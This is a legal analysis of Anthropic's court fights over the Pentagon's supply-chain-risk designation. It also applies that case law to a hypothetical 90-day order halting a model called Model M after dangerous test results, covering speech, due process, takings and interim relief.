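Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

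### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's four arguments, two of which are constitutional. Anthropic also argues that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

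Full courts rarely agree to rehear a panel's ruling, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this petition will probably succeed. In three major cases since 2018, the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that ruled for the executive. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20, and a party normally waits for the answer before going to the Supreme Court. The government had separately appealed Lin's preliminary injunction of March 2026, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

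For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. It cannot rely on section 3252 to do so, and it cannot stop a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated business.

### How much the statutes explain

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Katsas might have ruled for Anthropic if section 3252 had been the only statute in the case.

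Lin might still have ruled against the government under section 4713. The phrase "any person" would have removed one of Anthropic's arguments, but Lin had also found that the Pentagon considered no alternatives, changed its story and probably gave a false reason, and none of those findings depends on the word "adversary." Henderson applied the broader statute and still sided with Anthropic. The wording made a government victory possible, but that outcome also depended on how the judges approached the evidence.

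The Pentagon relied on Michael's memo in both cases, so the evidence was largely the same, but the definition of a risk changed which facts mattered. Anthropic's openness is strong evidence against a risk that requires sabotage, but it nearly proves the government's case if a risk requires only that a supplier can make its product refuse. The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to events after March, when the Pentagon heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them.

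The effect of deference is clearest in the requirement to consider milder measures, because the two statutes state it in nearly the same words. Lin looked for evidence that officials had considered an alternative and found only a repetition of the statute. Katsas accepted that a complete exclusion was quicker and more certain. The definitions also explain part of this difference, since ending a contract does more to prevent open refusals than to prevent hidden sabotage by a subcontractor. But the majority's reason would justify complete exclusion in almost every case, because a complete exclusion is nearly always simpler than a partial one. If the Pentagon did not give that reason itself, the court also came close to inventing a justification for an agency, which judges are not supposed to do.

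*Loper Bright* does not explain why the government won only one of the two cases, because both courts decided for themselves what Congress meant. Lin interpreted section 3252 without citing *Loper Bright*. The majority's reasoning on section 4713, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, rests on the words of the definition, not on any duty to accept the Pentagon's reading. Even before 2024, Chevron deference would probably not have covered an interpretation that officials adopted so quickly.

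### From a supplier to a shutdown

Both rulings would help a judge hearing the challenge to the 90-day order, but neither is very close to that case on its facts. Hegseth was deciding what the Pentagon would buy, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government may generally choose its suppliers much as a private business does. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude. The order against Model M instead stops other people from using the model. Most of the burden would fall on the developer and its customers, so a judge should expect the Secretary to have a better reason for rejecting milder measures than the convenience of stopping all use.

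Hegseth's ban on private companies dealing with Anthropic is the part of the dispute most like the 90-day order, and the government could not name a statute that authorized it. Pentagon officials had broad powers over procurement, but those powers did not extend to commerce unrelated to the military.

The evidence favors the Commerce Secretary much more than it favored the government in the Anthropic case. There, the government relied on its distrust of the company and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. The order against Model M rests on a measured difference between products, and the record before Lin contained no such measurement. A developer can also contest a measurement much more easily than it can disprove an official's distrust.

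The government might quote the D.C. Circuit on the unpredictability of AI models to argue that the Secretary need not show exactly how Model M would behave outside a test. This would be reasonable up to a point, because no forecast about a new technology can be exact. But the Pentagon was worried about a tool its own operations would depend on. If unpredictability alone were enough to take a model off the market, the Secretary could shut down every advanced AI model, and Lin's objection about other black boxes would be stronger.

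Motive would also matter differently if the statute's test were whether a model is dangerous. The developer's good intentions would be no defense, for much the same reason that Katsas gave, but they could still be relevant to the remedy. A developer that reports a weakness and offers to repair it gives the Secretary an alternative to consider, as Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers did.

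Officials could keep using Model M without necessarily undermining the order. Lin thought the government's talks with Anthropic about its newer Mythos model were hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur. But official use is easier to reconcile with a finding about a model's capabilities, since a government can want a powerful hacking tool for its own defenders and still think it too dangerous for the public.

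The order of events would matter under either court's approach. In the invented case, the testers finish their work before the Secretary acts, which avoids the worst problem in the Pentagon's record. The Secretary could recreate that problem by announcing the shutdown online before reading the results, or by asking the official who is negotiating with the developer to write the risk assessment. An angry post about the company would also give the developer's lawyers a reason to ask for emails and other evidence outside the administrative record, which a judge would probably never see without signs of bad faith.

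## Claims about speech, fair procedure and property

Anthropic also argued that the government had punished its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Lin accepted both claims, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both. The developer of Model M would make similar arguments against the 90-day order and add that the Secretary had taken away the use of its property.

Constitutional claims matter most when a statute bars ordinary judicial review, as the export statute does, because courts can usually still hear them under *Webster v. Doe*. An analysis in Lawfare makes the same point about section 3252, the statute in Lin's case.

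### Whether a model's output is speech

The developer's free-speech argument has three premises:

- Model M, or what it writes, is expression that the First Amendment protects.
- The order burdens that expression and does not merely stop a dangerous activity.
- The government cannot justify the burden under the test that applies.

The developer would support the first premise with two cases from the 1990s, when exporting strong encryption software required a license. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and ruled the licensing system unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never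 happened. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post several encryption programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that code also makes computers do things and that the government may regulate those effects under a more lenient test.

Neither case fits Model M very well. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that people could read. The 90-day order stops the developer only from running Model M for customers, not from publishing anything about it.

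The model's answers are a better candidate for protection as speech, since customers read them, but it is unclear whose speech they are because nobody at the developer chooses the words of a particular answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression, but Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a company left the selection to an AI model. In May 2025, a trial judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

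The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic gives developers some support for speech claims. Judge Katsas thought Claude's written "constitution" made its refusals hard to predict, but he also quoted Amodei's view that training on it gives the model a character and values. A developer could cite this training to argue that a model's answers reflect its makers' choices, somewhat as a magazine reflects its editor's. Four trade associations called Claude an "expressive product" in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

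The first premise is probably sound for ordinary answers, if only because customers have a right to read them. It is much weaker for the behavior that worried the Secretary. Model M attacked the simulated grid by sending commands to machines, and a command to open a circuit breaker expresses very little.

### Whether the order burdens speech

A law aimed at conduct can stop some speech without raising a First Amendment problem. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court allowed the closure, since the reason for it had nothing to do with books.

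The Secretary would say that the same is true of Model M. The comparison is imperfect, because selling books contributes nothing to prostitution, while Model M uses the same skills to debug a student's program and to break into a network. The Supreme Court avoided a similar question in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) by assuming that the law burdened speech and upholding it anyway. A judge could easily do the same with the 90-day order.

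The burden on speech would be much clearer if the Secretary tried to change Model M's output, for example by offering to lift the order once the model refused to discuss weaknesses in power grids at all. That condition would restrict a subject rather than a capability, and would also stop the model from helping engineers and journalists. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most such restrictions, and the government usually loses.

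### What the TikTok ruling allows

In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in January 2025, one week after hearing the case.

The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for laws that burden speech without targeting its content. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found such an interest in keeping China from collecting Americans' personal data. TikTok objected that no one had shown China using the app that way, but the justices answered that the government may act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They also did not require the government to use milder measures, such as TikTok's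 own proposal for protecting the data, because a law can pass intermediate scrutiny without being the least restrictive option.

This reasoning would help the Secretary, who also relies on a prediction and cannot point to a victim. But in the TikTok case the Court deferred to Congress, which acted by large majorities after the executive branch had negotiated with the company for years, whereas the Secretary is one official who decided within days.

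The order also fits its purpose less well than the TikTok law did. ByteDance's control exposed every user's data, so it made sense to cover every user. Very few of Model M's customers would attack a power grid, but the order cuts off all of them. A judge could accept the danger finding and still hold that the order burdens far more speech than necessary, if vetting customers or blocking requests for cyberattacks would work nearly as well. A similar concern helped persuade a judge to suspend the WeChat ban in 2020. The Secretary's best reply would be evidence that people can get around such safeguards.

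The developer could seek a stricter test by calling the order a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens, which courts almost never allow. The *Bernstein* panel viewed the encryption licenses that way, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse them. But a judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the 90-day order, because it depends on a test score and not on what the developer or its customers want to say.

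Limiting the order to foreign users would weaken the speech claim but not eliminate it. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but the developer would still have its own. Bernstein and Junger also brought their speech claims against export controls.

### Punishment for criticism

A company can also claim that the government retaliated against it for what its staff said. This claim does not depend on whether a model's output is speech. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government seriously harmed it, and that the speech caused the government to act. Lin and the D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic met the first two requirements but disagreed about causation.

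Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found strong evidence of retaliation in a government memo. In it, Michael listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons for the company's rising risk level. The government therefore had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin thought it had failed to do so, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

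Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline, writing that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a Reason post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes the passage. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei rejected the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling," because the post containing them also complained about the refusal to give the military full access. Henderson, dissenting on the statute, did not reach the question.

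Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing cannot settle this disagreement. Katsas has the better argument about Anthropic's earlier advocacy, which the Pentagon tolerated. Lin has the better argument about the memo, since its author would have had no reason to mention the press if only the contract mattered. The case is close enough that the burden of proof matters. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway.

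The two judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin's case included the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on private companies dealing with Anthropic. Both went well beyond what a contract dispute called for, which made them look more like punishment. The government has extra latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or customer, but Lin held that it could not claim that latitude here, because banning dealings between private companies is an exercise of regulatory power. The Commerce Secretary would also be acting as a regulator, and so would not get the extra latitude.

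The developer of Model M has no retaliation claim on the facts so far, because the order is based on ten test runs and nobody has mentioned the developer's opinions. An official's angry remark would probably not change that. In 2026 the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions because the president would have issued the executive order anyway, even though talking points issued with it were hostile to the unions. The developer would have a much stronger case if the Secretary had suspended Model M after a public quarrel and ignored a rival's model with the same score.

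### Notice, evidence and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law." A company with a protected interest at stake should normally learn what the government proposes, see the evidence and have a chance to answer before the decision takes effect. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards in reducing it, and the government's interest in acting without them.

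The company must first show that it has a protected interest. This was a problem for Anthropic, because nobody has a right to a government contract. Lin relied on a rule that protects a company's reputation when an official accusation comes with the loss of a legal right. In a 1971 case, a police chief in Wisconsin posted a woman's name in liquor stores as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. In Anthropic's case, the government accused the company of threatening national security, and the lost right was the chance to compete for federal work.

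The developer of Model M can rely on property instead, since it owns the model and has contracts with customers. Its best precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days. Ralls never saw the evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit still heard Ralls's procedural claim. It held that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not consider whether the wind farms were a threat.

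On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied similar rules to Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies," which made it ineligible for some government contracts. As Lin describes the ruling, the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and let it reply in writing before listing it, because officials had not demonstrated a particular need for speed and a general appeal to national security was not enough.

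Lin applied the same rule to Anthropic nine days later. The Pentagon's main error was believing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, which Anthropic could have corrected if the government had asked. Lin did not consider the risk from future versions of Claude an emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to install them. Secrecy did not justify the failure to ask either, because the government later filed its entire record publicly.

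Five weeks after the Hesai decision, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. It held that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion." The two statutes' different procedures only partly explain why the rulings differ, because the Pentagon offered to reconsider the section 3252 designation too. The judges mainly disagreed about whether the matter was too urgent for the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic before acting.

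Lin's view is more convincing on that point. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have waited a week or two for Anthropic's reply. The government could answer that new contracts were the urgent problem and that removing existing software safely takes time. In April the D.C. Circuit's judges said that how much urgency justifies shortened procedures is a novel and difficult question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

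### When the Secretary may act first

Courts have long let officials act before a hearing when waiting could cause serious harm, provided a prompt hearing follows. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize rotten poultry from a cold storage company without first hearing from the company. In 1981 the Court let inspectors immediately close a surface mine that threatened public safety, partly because the owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Warning the target can also defeat the purpose of an order, as when a group suspected of financing terrorism might move its money if it knew a freeze was coming.

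The Secretary could rely on the danger to the public but not on that last reason, because the developer is not going to hide Model M. Hackers might rush to use the model if they heard a shutdown was coming, but the Secretary could warn the developer confidentially. Even two days' notice would let the developer's engineers look for errors in the test. If officials had spent several weeks testing the model, a judge would want to know why they could not wait two more days. A letter from the developer disputing the results would count as a partial hearing, though it would count for much less if the developer had not seen the test logs.

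If the danger is real and immediate, a judge will probably excuse the lack of a hearing beforehand. The developer should then press for a prompt hearing afterwards. The Pentagon finally rejected Anthropic's objections 91 days after notifying the company. At that pace, the 90-day order would expire before the developer got an answer.

An order limited to exports would give the developer a weaker property claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1904, in a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The developer could still cite its existing contracts, and its American customers if it had to switch the model off for everyone.

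### Classified evidence

Some of the evidence against Model M might be classified, such as intelligence about foreign hackers or the details of the simulated attack. *Ralls* does not give a company the right to see classified material. The judge normally reads it without the company or its lawyers present, and has only the government's explanation to help assess it.

Courts have looked for ways to make the use of classified evidence fairer. In 2012 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in favor of an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. It held that the Treasury should have offered a substitute for the evidence where possible, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity gained little from this, because the judges thought that more information would not have changed the result. An AI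 developer might gain more, because its engineers could find a mistake in a test log that a judge would miss, and companies that work with the Pentagon already have some staff with clearances.

The government also has reasons to keep its main evidence unclassified. In the TikTok case it submitted secret evidence, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered the secret evidence, because such evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. If the Secretary can support the danger finding with test results that the developer has seen, a judge can uphold the order without relying on secret evidence.

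### Compensation for a taking

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this applied when the government claimed part of farmers' raisin crops, and it would almost certainly apply if officials seized Model M's weights and ran the model themselves. The 90-day order leaves the weights with the developer and only restricts their use.

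A temporary restriction is rarely a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Judges instead consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. If newer models would overtake Model M within a year, a 90-day restriction would take up about a quarter of its useful life. That is a large loss, but courts have denied compensation for larger ones. The Court has also warned that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulations, which may make the goods worthless. Since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, AI developers can hardly claim that a shutdown is unforeseeable. A judge would also be reluctant to make the government pay for preventing an attack on the power grid.

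Winning a takings claim would not let the developer switch Model M back on. The Constitution allows the government to take property as long as it pays, so the remedy is money. A large claim would go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court in Washington, probably long after the order had expired.

### Ranking the claims

Against the 90-day order as described, the claims rank as follows:

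| Claim | Prospects | What the developer would win |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | Good if no prompt hearing follows the order, weaker if one does | The unclassified evidence and a chance to reply |
| Burden on speech | Uncertain, and dependent on whether milder measures would work | An end to the order, or a narrower one |
| Taking of property | Poor | Money |
| Retaliation | None without evidence of motive | An end to the order |

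The procedural claim comes first because the law is fairly settled and a judge can accept it without deciding whether software counts as speech or how dangerous Model M is. If there were evidence that the Secretary wanted to silence the developer, the retaliation claim would come first, because the government can't defend its action by citing a test score it would not have acted on without that motive.

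But a procedural win might not get Model M running again. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit sent the listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as it had done earlier with groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because it also violated the statute. If a judge left the 90-day order in force while the Secretary held a proper hearing, the order might run its full term.

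The developer should therefore bring the procedural and speech claims together. Documents it obtains through the procedural claim might show that officials never considered limiting Model M to vetted customers, which would greatly strengthen the speech claim.

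## Interim relief and the speed of the courts

Finally, the developer argues that the court should suspend the 90-day order now, because the 90 days will be over before any final judgment. A court can do this with a stay, which suspends the order itself, or a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce it while the case continues. Judging by recent cases, the ruling on interim relief would probably be the only one early enough to affect whether customers could use Model M.

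### How long the courts take

The table counts days from each government action and then puts a 90-day order on the same timetable.

| Government action | First major ruling | What happened next | Final judgment | A 90-day order on this timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Day 56: the trade court strikes them down | Day 57: an appeals court suspends that ruling | Day 324: the Supreme Court rules against the tariffs | Runs its full term |
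| Workplace vaccine rule, November 5, 2021 | Day 1: an appeals court suspends it | Day 42: another appeals court revives it. Day 69: the Supreme Court suspends it again | None, because OSHA withdrew the rule on day 82 | In force for about 28 days |
| Action against Anthropic, California case, February 27, 2026 | Day 27: the judge grants an injunction | Day 34: the injunction takes effect | Day 181, in the trial court | In force for 34 days |
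| Designation of Anthropic, D.C. Circuit case, March 3, 2026 | Day 36: the court refuses a stay | Day 77: the court hears argument | Day 206, subject to a request for rehearing | Runs its full term |

In the tariff case, the government won the key interim ruling and kept collecting tariffs for almost nine months after the trade court had ruled against it. Levin puts the total at more than $200 billion in an essay in The Regulatory Review. Importers can claim refunds, although the refund program has had complications. The developer of Model M, however, could not get back customers who moved to a rival during a shutdown.

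The D.C. Circuit took 206 days even though it had agreed to hurry. After hearing argument in May, the judges asked for more briefs. In June, after the Pentagon refused to reconsider, they combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first, and the last brief on that petition did not arrive until August.

Courts can move faster. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. A ruling at that pace would still come more than halfway through the 90-day order. Negotiation may be faster still, since the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. A developer therefore has a reason to negotiate even if its legal case is good.

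### The four factors

A court deciding whether to grant a stay uses a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case:

- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay harm the other parties?
- What does the public interest favor?

The test for a preliminary injunction is nearly the same. When the government is the opponent, the last two factors merge, because courts treat the government's interest as the public's. Courts weigh the factors differently. The federal appeals court in San Francisco, for example, will sometimes grant an injunction on a weaker legal case if the applicant faces much greater hardship than its opponent.

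Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a court can award money later. It can count when the defendant is the federal government, which generally does not have to pay damages for an unlawful order. The developer of Model M should therefore have little trouble proving some irreparable harm, but more trouble proving that the harm outweighs a possible attack on a power grid.

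A court weighing interim relief can deny it on national security grounds alone. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups argued that Navy sonar training off southern California would injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted two restrictions a trial judge had put on the training. It accepted senior officers' statements that sailors needed realistic practice, and held that this need outweighed the possible harm to whales. It did not decide whether the Navy had probably broken the law.

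The Court took nearly the opposite approach to the workplace vaccine rule. The government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, and opponents predicted that it would cost billions of dollars. The majority wrote that it was "not our role to weigh such tradeoffs" and suspended the rule because it thought OSHA probably lacked the power to issue it. A developer with a clear argument about the statute should therefore put it first, since a judge who finds the statute unclear is more likely to consider how dangerous the model may be.

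Interim relief also depends on the statute the government uses. The export statute excludes section 705 of the APA, the usual basis for suspending an agency's order. A developer could still ask for an injunction on a constitutional or ultra vires claim, but it would have to show that this harder claim was likely to succeed. In the Anthropic case, the government suggested that the procurement statute left the D.C. Circuit no power to grant a stay. The judges did not have to decide this because they refused the stay anyway.

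### Commercial loss and military need

On March 26, 2026, Judge Lin blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under section 3252. Three nearly signed deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed. Anthropic's chief financial officer expected the government's actions to reduce the company's 2026 revenue by between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars. Lin thought the damage risked "crippling the company," and also treated the probable violations of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in themselves.

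The government feared that Anthropic would sabotage a model in the government's security systems. Lin addressed this fear in the terms of the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) states that it "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products," so the Pentagon could protect itself by lawfully choosing another supplier. Lin delayed the order for seven days to give the government time to ask an appeals court to step in.

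Thirteen days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called it "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. They gave more weight to the prospect of "judicial management" of how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war. They considered Anthropic's constitutional claims mainly financial too, because it had not shown that the government's actions had made it speak less. They did not consider who was likely to win. Judge Henderson noted no dissent from this unsigned opinion but voted for Anthropic in September, so a judge's refusal of a stay does not reliably predict that judge's final vote.

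The two courts disagreed most about what interim relief would make the military do. The D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier, but did not explain why an order worded like Lin's could not have prevented that. Its better point was that a stay might have let contractors go on using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's own statements also hurt its case. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and told employees that the dispute was making the company popular. The judges quoted both remarks as reasons to doubt the size of the company's losses. A chief executive who reassures customers about an order may weaken the company's request to suspend it.

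The two rulings left Anthropic unable to take part in Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The government appealed Lin's injunction on April 2 without seeking an emergency stay, and on April 22 it asked to pause the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

In the August ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin held it against the government that officials had lived with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it, and refused to delay the final order by even seven days. The lack of identified harm is reasonable evidence against the danger but not conclusive, because the other designation was still protecting the Pentagon's systems. Such evidence would be weaker for Model M. If a judge suspended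 the 90-day order, a month without an attack would be poor evidence against a serious but unlikely danger.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help the Secretary less than it helped Hegseth in two respects. Nobody would be asking the military to buy anything, and the order would affect all of Model M's customers, so the developer's loss would be harder to describe as contained. But preventing an attack on a power grid is a more important interest than choosing a supplier, if the Secretary can show that an attack is reasonably likely.

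### A developer that waits

A company that says it faces immediate harm should not take months to sue. On May 7, 2026, Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, and the ban was due to take effect on August 1. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, claiming that the ban violated the First Amendment. It asked for emergency relief two days later.

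Judge Donovan Frank first refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that usually lasts about two weeks. He wrote that xAI's delay "suggests that harm is not immediate" (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, 2026). On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction too. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes his view that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. Frank also found that the public interest strongly favored the state. The ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks challenges to state AI laws.

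That ruling lasted four weeks. On October 2 a federal appeals court granted xAI the injunction, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had told the appeals court that it did not wait too long. The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges agreed. By the time of the order, the law had applied to xAI for 62 days.

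If the developer of Model M waited 81 days, as xAI did, only nine days of the order would be left for a court to suspend. Anthropic filed both of its cases six days after Hegseth signed the designations. A judge would probably excuse a few days of serious negotiation, but the developer should prepare its court papers while it negotiates.

### Two ways to be wrong

A judge ruling on interim relief has to act before knowing who is right. If the judge wrongly suspends the 90-day order, someone may use Model M in an attack that the order would have prevented. If the judge wrongly leaves the order in force, the developer loses revenue and market position.

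Judge Richard Posner expressed this choice as a formula in a 1986 dispute between two companies. A court should grant an injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the probability that the applicant will win the case, H₁ is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the court refuses, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court grants the injunction.

Suppose the developer has a 60 percent chance of winning and would lose $5 billion during the shutdown. Multiplying these gives $3 billion for the left side. Suppose also that an attack would cost $200 billion, and that restoring Model M would raise the chance of an attack during the 90 days by 1 percentage point. The expected harm is $2 billion, and multiplying that by the government's 40 percent chance of winning gives $0.8 billion. This is less than $3 billion, so the judge should suspend the order. If Model M raised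 the chance of an attack by more than 3.75 percentage points, the judge should leave the order in force.

Judges rarely do this arithmetic, and ten simulated runs could not establish the probability of an attack, but the formula shows which facts matter. The Secretary needs evidence about how much Model M adds to what hackers can already do with the best public model, and the developer needs evidence about losses it could not recover later.

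The formula is also flawed in a case like this one because it gives the danger less weight when the government is likely to lose, even though Model M would be just as dangerous if the statute did not cover it. A judge who thinks the Secretary probably lacks legal power has to decide whether to tolerate that danger until Congress acts. In the vaccine case, the Supreme Court was willing to do so.

The two errors also differ in how far a court can undo them. If a judge suspends the order by mistake while the developer runs Model M on its own servers, the judge can reinstate the order, although that would not undo an attack that had already happened. But if the developer published the model's weights in the meantime, anyone could copy them, and no later judgment could recall the copies. A judge inclined to suspend the order should therefore require the developer to keep the weights private until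 the case ends, and could also limit access to vetted customers. These conditions would greatly reduce the risk while restoring most of the developer's revenue, unless its business depended on releasing the weights.

Judge Robert Warren faced a similar choice in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He recognized that banning the article would seriously damage press freedom, but he banned it because he thought that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." About six months later, others published much the same information and the government dropped its case. Avoiding irreversible harm is a good reason for caution, but shutting down a model achieves little if rival developers are about to release models that can do the same thing.

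Leaving the order in force can also do permanent damage. A large developer would probably survive a lost quarter, but a small company that had built its product on Model M might not. With an order this short, a court would often do best to suspend it conditionally and then hold a quick hearing.

### Winning after the order has expired

If the developer wins, the court normally cancels, or vacates, the order. But it can instead send the order back for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. In choosing, judges consider how serious the agency's mistakes were and how disruptive cancelling the order would be. In 2012 the federal appeals court in San Francisco left a flawed air pollution rule in place because cancelling it would have been economically disastrous and could have caused blackouts. The Secretary could make a similar argument about Model M, since the danger is an attack on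 the grid.

A court can sensibly let an agency correct a permanent rule without vacating it if the agency can fix the rule's faults. Doing the same for a 90-day order gives officials the wrong incentive, because a badly explained order would last as long as a well-explained one. Vacatur gives officials a reason to justify an order properly before issuing it, but only if the court vacates the order before it expires.

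Cancelling an order does not stop officials from issuing another, so Lin also granted Anthropic a permanent injunction that forbids agencies from resuming the president's boycott. The Supreme Court suggested in 2010 that an injunction is unnecessary if vacatur alone repairs the harm, but Lin found that vacatur would not be enough. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what is needed to give the people who sued complete relief, so if a customer sued over Model M and won, an injunction might restore access only for that customer. The Court did not decide whether the same limit applies to vacatur.

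The government can also issue orders faster than courts can review them by renewing each one as it expires, as the Department of Energy did with the Campbell coal plant. A Secretary could sign a new order against Model M every 90 days, each with its own record for the developer to challenge. The tactic would become less effective over time. Once a court had ruled on the statute's meaning, the developer could use that ruling against every later order. The Secretary would also find it harder to claim that there was no time for a hearing. But a government that loses under one statute can try another, as President Trump did when he reimposed some of the tariffs.

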